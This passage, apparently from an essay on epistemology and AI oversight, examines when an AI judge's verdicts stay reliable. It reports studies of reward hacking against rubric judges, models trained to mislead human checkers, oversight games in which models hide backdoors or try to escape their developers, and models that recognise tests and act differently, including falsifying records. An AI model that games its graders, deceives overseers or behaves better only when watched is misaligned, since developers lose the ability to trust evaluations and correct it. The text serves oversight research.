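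A better judge helps more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected the credit a model had newly won on individual criteria since the previous check. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. Before training, the same judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria, though these figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones, which cover only new credits. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel rejected between 15% and 28% of new credits, and the share did not rise during training.

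Even training against the stronger judge did not guarantee better answers. Strong models preferred the trained model when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged without a rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A judge can therefore reliably tell whether an answer meets the criteria while its verdicts become a worse guide to whether the answer is good.

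Training can exploit human judges too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check each answer from models before and after they were trained on a reward based on human preferences. The models became no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about stories and by 18.3% on programming.

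### When the model is more capable than the judge

A judge may also become less reliable because the model it oversees has become more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. Depending on the game, the model argues for a false answer in a debate, hides a backdoor in a program, plays the secret killer in the party game Mafia, or tries to escape from its developer in a simulation. They rated the players much as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%.

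The overseer's estimated chance of success when the other model's general rating was 400 points higher was 9.4% in the escape game, 10.0% with backdoors, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate, where choosing at random would succeed half the time. These estimates already allow for intermediate steps in which each trusted model helps to oversee a somewhat stronger one. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

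As models became more capable, overseers improved faster than their opponents in debate, Mafia and the escape game, but more slowly in the backdoor game. The games are simpler than real oversight, and Engels and colleagues instructed models to act as adversaries instead of training them to. This makes the exact percentages less informative than the general finding that an overseer's success depends on its opponent. A company that upgrades its coding agents but keeps the same judge therefore needs new evidence about the judge's reliability.

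### Models that recognise tests

Tests can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines models' reasoning about how they are graded or monitored. During a stage of training meant to improve the capabilities of the company's o3 model, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, though that stage included no alignment tests.

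Such remarks may disappear without the problem going away. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, the share of responses with reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% late in that stage to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or still reasoned about oversight without mentioning it.

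Models can behave worse when they detect that they are being tested. In a December 2026 post about measuring alignment, OpenAI reports that models that often reasoned about grading respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them. OpenAI adds that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify.

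OpenAI studied models doing tasks rather than judging them, but an AI judge is also a model. If it recognises a planted fault as a test, it may examine that patch more or less carefully than ordinary work. Test cases drawn from real work should be harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* tests this approach by having a new model continue real conversations. For behaviours whose frequency changed substantially, these simulations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for deliberately challenging prompts. However, according to the December post, when a simulation has to invent the responses of software tools, inconsistencies can reveal that it is artificial.

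### Which outputs, and when?

Reliabilists have to specify which outputs and which period count when they call a judge reliable. In the training example, the judge is right about 97% of outputs before training and 47% after 90 rounds. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, argues that any plausible choice of period gives the theory implausible implications. For a developer, the natural choice is the judge's accuracy on what the current model produces, given how the company now selects outputs. (This is one way of answering the generality problem.)

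On that choice, reliability depends on more than the judge. Suppose the firm that supplies the coding agents secretly trains them to satisfy the company's judge. The engineers could lose their justification for believing its verdicts, though neither the judge nor their evidence about it has changed. A reliabilist can accept this. If someone puts a heater next to a thermometer, reading it is no longer a reliable way to find out the temperature of the room, even for people who can't see the heater.

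A company that knows it has trained its agents against its own judge, and knows about reward hacking, has reason to treat the judge's approval as weaker evidence that a patch works. This reason is an undercutting defeater, so a well-informed developer who uses verdicts as rewards is no longer justified in trusting the judge by default. Because reliabilists also have a condition about defeaters, she may lose her justification on their view too, even if the judge has no blind spots that training could exploit.

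Internalists have to require up-to-date evidence. If a developer tested her judge properly in March and has trained her agents since then, she, like the developer in Case C, needs a reason to think that the result carries over to the agents' new patches. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to it and built new tests from the failures.

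Training a model against a judge also makes the judge's verdicts less useful as evidence. Someone who rewards a model for satisfying their only good judge may improve the model but have no good way to find out whether they have.

### Fresh checks and judges kept out of training

If engineers can establish the right answers for some current outputs, they can keep testing the judge, and a small sample may be enough to reveal a collapse in its reliability. After 90 rounds in the training example, a random sample of 20 accepted outputs would contain about ten bad ones. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) develops a method that tests continuously by checking randomly chosen outputs against ground truth and adjusting the thresholds for accepting and rejecting. The paper proves that both error rates will very probably stay close to their targets.

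Fresh checks don't help with patches that nobody can check, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that the errors which survive training tend to be the ones people miss.

A developer can instead keep one judge out of training and use it only to test the result. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* explains why this matters. Suppose that nine in ten ideas for training an AI would produce a misaligned one, and that a test correctly classifies 90% of aligned AIs and 90% of misaligned ones. An AI that passes then has an even chance of being aligned, up from one in ten. But if training rewards the AI for passing, it may learn to pass whether or not it is aligned, and then passing leaves its chance of being aligned at one in ten. The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a phrase. The test stops working if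 the phrase is put on a poster offering a million pounds for a translation, because people who speak no French will look it up.

Selection remains a problem even when a judge is held back from training. The same post considers a pessimistic case in which 1% of AIs are aligned and aligned AIs are only twice as likely to pass as the others. Passing raises the chance of alignment to about 2%, so a developer who retrains until a model passes will almost certainly end up with a misaligned one. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment. Developers therefore have to choose which measures to train on and which to hold back, and the ones they hold back determine how well they can assess the trained model's alignment.

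The rubric experiments show that a judge kept out of training can reveal a decline that the training judge misses. It is less useful for confirming that no decline has occurred, because leading models share many errors, and a trick that fools the training judge may fool the other judge too. Cost is also a problem, since Claude cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini and Yang and colleagues could afford to use it only for occasional checks.

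Mahmoud and colleagues tested a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in front of it, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. The more the model has absorbed the rubric's criteria, the less difference the rubric should make. Across four training runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But the researchers needed the panel to confirm that the signal worked, and four runs are too few to show that it would work for other judges.

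Some checks have a guarantee that training cannot weaken. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes checks in which a person puts a series of challenges to a model, and a false claim has only a limited chance of passing each one. If that chance is at most a half, a false claim has at most about a 0.1% chance of passing ten rounds. If the person also has up to a 10% chance of carrying out each round incorrectly, the limit rises to 55% for one round and about 0.25% for ten. These limits hold however the model adapts its answers, so a developer using such a check doesn't need to know whether the outputs have changed.

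Random tests can provide this kind of guarantee for some software. If a patch gives wrong results on at least half of possible inputs, each randomly chosen input has at least an even chance of exposing the fault, whoever wrote the patch and whatever they were trained to do. Random tests would almost never expose a fault that only one rare input triggers. A language model's opinion of a patch comes with no such guarantee.
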